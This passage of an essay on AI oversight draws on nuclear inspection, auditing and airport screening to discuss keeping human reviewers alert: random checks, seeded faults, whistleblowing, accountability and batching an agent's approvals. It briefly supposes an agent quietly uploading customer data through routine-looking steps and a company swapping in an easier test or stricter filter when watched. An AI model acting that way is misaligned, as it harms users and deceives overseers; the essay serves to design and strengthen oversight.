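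Surprise should matter more when a company can quickly change what an inspector sees. A factory can't install a new fire escape overnight, but an AI company could switch a safety filter to a stricter setting in minutes. An evaluator who gives a week's notice before testing the filter might not learn how well it works at its usual setting.

### Random or risk-based checks?

NRC inspectors choose what to examine according to risk, which the agency calls a "smart" sample, as opposed to a random one. An example shows why it prefers this. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 sites and can inspect ten a year. Ten sites each have a 20% chance of a serious fault, and the other 90 each have a 1% chance. If the regulator never misses a fault at a site it inspects, it will find an average of two a year by inspecting the ten riskiest sites and about 0.3 by inspecting ten at random.

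Risk-based selection is far better if the risk estimates are right, but if they are wrong, the regulator may never find out. Suppose each of the 90 supposedly safe sites really has a 10% chance of a fault. Those sites would contain about nine faults, and the regulator would find none because it inspects only the other ten. The sites' operators would also know that no inspector was coming. A good record or a reassuring self-report can cause this problem by moving a site into the safe group.

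NRC warns inspectors in its manual that risk rankings don't fully capture the importance of passive components, which do their job without moving or switching on. The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse was a passive component, and NRC considered the plant a good performer. Ranking plants by past performance and ranking parts by calculated risk could both have directed inspectors elsewhere.

The regulator could combine the two methods by inspecting eight of the riskiest sites and choosing two of the others at random. It would then find about 1.6 faults a year instead of two, but no site could be sure of avoiding inspection. If the sites it considered safe were ten times as risky as it believed, it would find about two faults among them in ten years instead of the expected 0.2. This would reveal the mistake slowly, so a regulator with dangerous sites should probably make more than two random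 checks a year.

### Ways around the main overseer

If the main overseer has relaxed anyway, information can still reach someone else. A whistleblower can describe a test that the company left out of its report. An outsider with access to the company's raw logs can read them without waiting for a summary, and a second team can repeat part of the work.

These channels limit the damage because they don't depend on the main overseer's vigilance. Suppose an alert evaluator finds 30% of a company's faults, but after some good years she finds only 5%. If nobody else is looking, the share of faults that go unnoticed rises from 70% to 95%. Now suppose employees also report 20% of faults to someone outside the company and a second team finds 30%, with all three sources independent of one another. The share that goes unnoticed then rises from 39% to 53%, so her lapse adds about 14 percentage points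 instead of 25.

Whistleblowing can't work as a safeguard if every report goes to someone who has already decided to trust the company. At the aviation regulator's office that oversaw Southwest Airlines, an inspector repeatedly raised concerns, but the office still didn't review the airline's system for tracking safety orders.

Raw data helps only if somebody reads it, but a later reviewer can still check the months that the main overseer skipped. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to models' inner workings, training information, governance records and staff. But the company produces most of this material, so an auditor who suspects tampering would need to collect some evidence herself.

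A second team adds most when it starts from the evidence. If it only reads the first team's report, it will tend to repeat the first team's mistakes. The technical agency in Gujarat went back to the plants and took new measurements. For an AI company, the equivalent would be rerunning a test on the same version of the model.

The Gujarat experiment tested a second team, but only together with the changes to assignment and pay. Although the team re-checked only a sample of readings, auditors' reports became more accurate across the plants in the new system, so the prospect of a re-check may have made the auditors more careful. The experiment didn't test whistleblowing or access to raw data. Lee's study used complaints to a federal agency as a sign that audit committees had failed, and didn't measure how much misconduct the complaints revealed.

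## What keeps an individual reviewer alert?

An evaluator who is independent, properly paid and subject to re-checks can still stop noticing problems after forty clean reports. Airport security officers face an extreme version of this. The bags they X-ray hardly ever contain real bombs, so many airports show them fake ones.

### Planting faults among real work

The technique, threat image projection, adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the image was added. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, someone searches the bag. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, cite Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

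Planted images make threats less rare and also measure how well each officer detects them. Under EU rules, officers who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

There is better evidence that planted images measure how well officers detect threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who caught more planted images also caught more smuggled items. The average detection rate in the covert tests was 79%. If a typical officer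 caught that share, an officer who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images would catch about 85%.

These results don't show that planting images makes officers more alert, because the study had no comparison group working without planted images. The argument that planting increases alertness comes mainly from experiments in which people missed rare targets. Officers at the airport caught a growing share of planted images over the four years, but they may have learned to recognise the images. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, and the airport said only that it replaced at least 10% of them a year.

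### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in the logs that an evaluator reviews, and she catches them all. If her true catch rate were only 86%, she would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.86²⁰), so the manager can be 95% confident that her rate is above about 86%. If she misses one, that lower bound drops to 78%. To show with the same confidence that her rate is above 95%, she would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row.

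Planted faults expose a poor reviewer much sooner. Someone who catches 13.6% of them, like the average tester in Anthropic's experiment, will almost certainly miss at least one of the first three.

Twenty faults are too few to rank reviewers, though. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per officer before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. With 20 images, their formula gives about 32%, so most of the variation would be luck. Later in the study it took 189 images to reach 70%, because nearly everyone scored well and officers differed less. Managers need more data to penalise low scorers than to check whether anyone is paying attention.

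Seeded faults are easiest to use when there is a lot to review. If an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and 3% of the requests are planted, the user will see about 20 planted requests in a week. An evaluator who receives a dozen reports a year would need several errors in each. Someone other than the company being evaluated should choose the faults, since the company could choose ones it didn't mind the evaluator finding. Whoever plants them must also be able to remove them, so that a planted command never runs and a false figure doesn't stay in the records.

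The 86% also applies only to faults like the planted ones. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 planted images, the officers considered about a third unrealistic, including 65% of those projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay where no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. An officer could learn to spot bad image editing instead of weapons. Similarly, a programmer might notice that a planted bug doesn't look like her agent's usual code.

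The difficulty of planted defects matters as well as their realism. Some of the silent defects used by Dissanayake and colleagues were far harder to find than others, so a manager could make almost any reviewer look good or bad by choosing which defects to plant. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) recommend a large set of planted items that represents what screening officers need to detect.

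Planted threats can also falsely reassure reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that if officers encounter threats only as planted images, they may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that nothing in it was planted. They therefore recommend keeping covert tests. An AI equivalent might be to have an agent actually make a dangerous mistake in a disposable copy of a project and see whether its user notices.

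### Credit for checks that find nothing

Most careful checks find nothing wrong, which can count against the person who makes them. Joseph Brazel and three colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking auditors to evaluate a staff member who had followed up inconsistent evidence. According to a summary by IFAC, the international accountants' federation, evaluators rewarded her if the extra work uncovered a misstatement but marked her down significantly if the inconsistency had an innocent explanation. The researchers called this the outcome effect. Her decision to investigate was equally justified in both cases, and evaluators acknowledged that it was appropriate even when they marked her down.

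Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found the effect again in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*. Having the staff member explain in the budget file why the work had taken longer than planned didn't help. In related experiments, getting her superior's approval before doing the work didn't help either.

This could teach auditors to stop checking even if they don't trust the client. Suppose one justified investigation in 20 finds a misstatement. An auditor who follows up every warning sign will then get a worse evaluation 19 times out of 20. In one of Brazel's later experiments, 26% of the auditors had never detected a material misstatement. The evaluator of an AI company could learn to stop checking in the same way. After a year of opening logs that match the reports, she has cost her employer $12,000 and found nothing, while a colleague who only read the reports looks more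 efficient.

Researchers disagree about whether supervisors punish fruitless checks. If auditors who find a misstatement get higher ratings than those who don't, supervisors may be rewarding the find or penalising the lack of one. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues ran two experiments with practising auditors to distinguish these explanations. They found a reward for finding a misstatement but no penalty for finding nothing, even when the work ran over budget. If they are right, an auditor loses nothing by checking and sometimes gains, which is a much better incentive than a penalty for fruitless checks.

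An isolated reward for a justified check can backfire, although rewarding such checks whatever they find is the obvious remedy. An early version of *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* describes an experiment in which 112 auditors imagined they had recently done justified extra work and found nothing. Half received a good evaluation for it and half a middling one. They then reviewed a company whose sales were growing while other measures, such as its number of customers, were falling.

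Auditors who had received the good evaluation tended to see it as luck that wouldn't be repeated, which made them less inclined to investigate further. They recognised that the more severe warning signs didn't fit the company's account, but were no more likely to act on them. They seem to have preferred keeping the good evaluation to risking it on another check. In the published version, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer also report that auditors became more sceptical when a supervisor consistently rewarded fruitless checks. So a manager who wants an evaluator to keep opening the logs has to give her credit every time she does, even if she finds nothing.

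Supervisors can learn to evaluate staff more fairly. *A Matter of Perspective* (Brown and Millar, 2023) tested a prompt that asked supervisors to put themselves in the staff auditor's position before evaluating her. They also jotted down a few notes about the challenges she had faced (Mitchael, *A Mile in Their Shoes*). According to a conference abstract of the paper, these supervisors were equally likely to rate her above expectations whether or not she had found a misstatement. This result concerns their ratings, not whether staff checked more afterwards.

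Seeded faults might help here too, because they give a careful reviewer something to find. Her manager could then judge her by how many she caught, even in a year when the company made no mistakes.

### Accountability and deciding first

People also check more when they expect to answer for the result. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Their participants used an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem and sometimes gave instructions that contradicted more reliable information. Participants overlooked fewer of the missed problems and followed fewer of the wrong instructions when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

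The study attributed missed problems to lapses in vigilance. It attributed people's willingness to follow wrong instructions partly to a belief that the machine had better judgement. Accountability therefore seems to help against both inattention and misplaced confidence in the machine. What people are accountable for probably matters, since an evaluator whose manager asks only how many reports she finished has a reason to skim them.

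Another approach makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs in an experiment with 199 people. In one, participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's. In another they had to wait for its answer, and in a third they had to ask for it. People were less likely to accept wrong answers with these designs than when they were just shown an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

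That unpopularity is a serious problem for software companies, whose users can switch to a competitor or turn the feature off. A 30-second pause before each of 100 daily approvals also adds up to 50 minutes a day. The evaluator could use the same method in ten minutes a month. Before opening the monthly report, she would write down which tests she expects to see and which failures would be likely for a model of this kind. She would then be more likely to notice a missing test.

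Some software already interrupts people to check whether they are paying attention. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built such checks into a tool that suggests code to students, described in *To Tab or Not to Tab*. Students who accepted suggestions more often did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer looking at suggestions did better. This suggests that the checks measure attention, but it isn't evidence that they made anyone more careful.

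### What could employers and developers do?

Mitchell and colleagues bring many of these ideas together in their proposals for people who oversee AI agents. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses, with prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a consequential approval. They want employers to enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, train them to notice when they are tired, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Their paper doesn't test these proposals, and most of the support comes from other settings:

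| Proposal | Closest evidence | Tested with AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pauses | People made better use of AI advice when they had to think first | No |
| Breaks and rotation | Flight simulation and airport screening | No |
| Training about fatigue | People can sometimes tell when they have been less thorough than usual | Only indirectly |
| Practice without AI | Observations of skill loss in industry and medicine | No |
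| Seeded faults | Airport screening and coding experiments | Yes, but only to measure vigilance |
| Tracking review time | Programmers who took longer resolved more defects | Yes, but only as a correlation |

Rotation has some experimental support. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display while they did two other tasks. Participants detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the automated task themselves for ten minutes, and afterwards they detected significantly more failures than the rest. This kind of rotation takes minutes and keeps the same person on the job, so it avoids the knowledge loss caused by moving an inspector to another plant. A programmer could do something similar by writing one function herself each morning.

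Breaks plausibly help reviewers stay alert, but the evidence is less precise than rules on screen time suggest. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport officers with a heavy workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes. The initial drop was only 2%, but the decline sped up as the shift went on. The EU limits officers to 20 minutes at the X-ray screen, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

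Training people to notice their own fatigue may work better than the misplaced confidence of participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study suggests, because people may have some sense of when they have checked less carefully than usual. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, out of five, on the one they resolved. But they gave these ratings after finishing each task, so it isn't clear that they could have noticed in time to do something about it.

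Automated measures of attention are less promising. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish resolved defects from missed ones in the same experiment. Typing did, but an employer who scored reviewers by how much they typed would have given the better ones lower scores. Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking.

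Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to game the measure. A user who knows that her manager tracks review time can leave a request open while she makes coffee. A test with seeded faults is harder to pass without looking at the work. The paper also recommends that reviewers not benefit from approving the work, but this is difficult when the reviewer is the agent's user, who wants the job finished.

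### Many small approvals or fewer large reviews?

How much a reviewer notices may also depend on how developers divide up the work. Suppose a user has 30 minutes a day to supervise an agent that takes 100 actions. She can spend 18 seconds approving each action separately, or 15 minutes reviewing each of two batches of 50. Mitchell and colleagues favour batches that each contain a logical unit of work, such as all the changes needed to add one feature.

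Approving each step separately works best when a single step is visibly dangerous and hard to reverse, such as deleting a database, because a review at the end of the day would find the mistake too late. But Anthropic's testers blocked very few dangerous commands when they had to approve each one.

Larger reviews are better for catching faults that are visible only across several steps. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a temporary folder, compress the folder and upload it to a backup service. Each request looks routine, and by the time the agent asks to upload the folder, the user may have forgotten what is in it. If she saw all three steps together, she would be more likely to ask why customer data was leaving the company.

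Batching also raises the share of reviews that contain a fault. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer checks actions in batches of 50, about one batch in 20 will contain a dangerous action. That may make it easier for her to stay alert, although she still has to find the dangerous action among the 50. If the batches are too large, she will skim them, which brings back the original problem.

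A larger review helps only if the reviewer uses the extra time well. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had a complete function to examine but still missed most silent defects. One participant who did better noticed that the example supplied with the task didn't test whether the code ignored capital letters, ran that test, and found the defect.

The two methods can be combined. The agent could ask the user to approve its plan, which users reject far more often than individual commands, and after that ask only before steps it can't undo. It could complete the reversible steps without asking and present them as a batch. If this reduced 100 approvals a day to five, a user with 30 minutes a day for oversight could spend a full minute on each approval and 25 minutes reviewing the rest. The danger is that someone has to decide in advance which steps are reversible, and could get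 it wrong. Sending an email to a customer, for example, is as easy as saving a draft but can't be undone.

The evaluator could similarly spend an hour on each month's logs, or four hours on each of three months chosen at random. An hour may be enough to confirm that the figures match, but not to notice that the company switched to an easier test in August and kept the old description. Four hours might be enough to notice the switch, if she compares the test with an earlier version. She would miss a problem confined to a month she didn't review, so the longer reviews are better for problems that persist.
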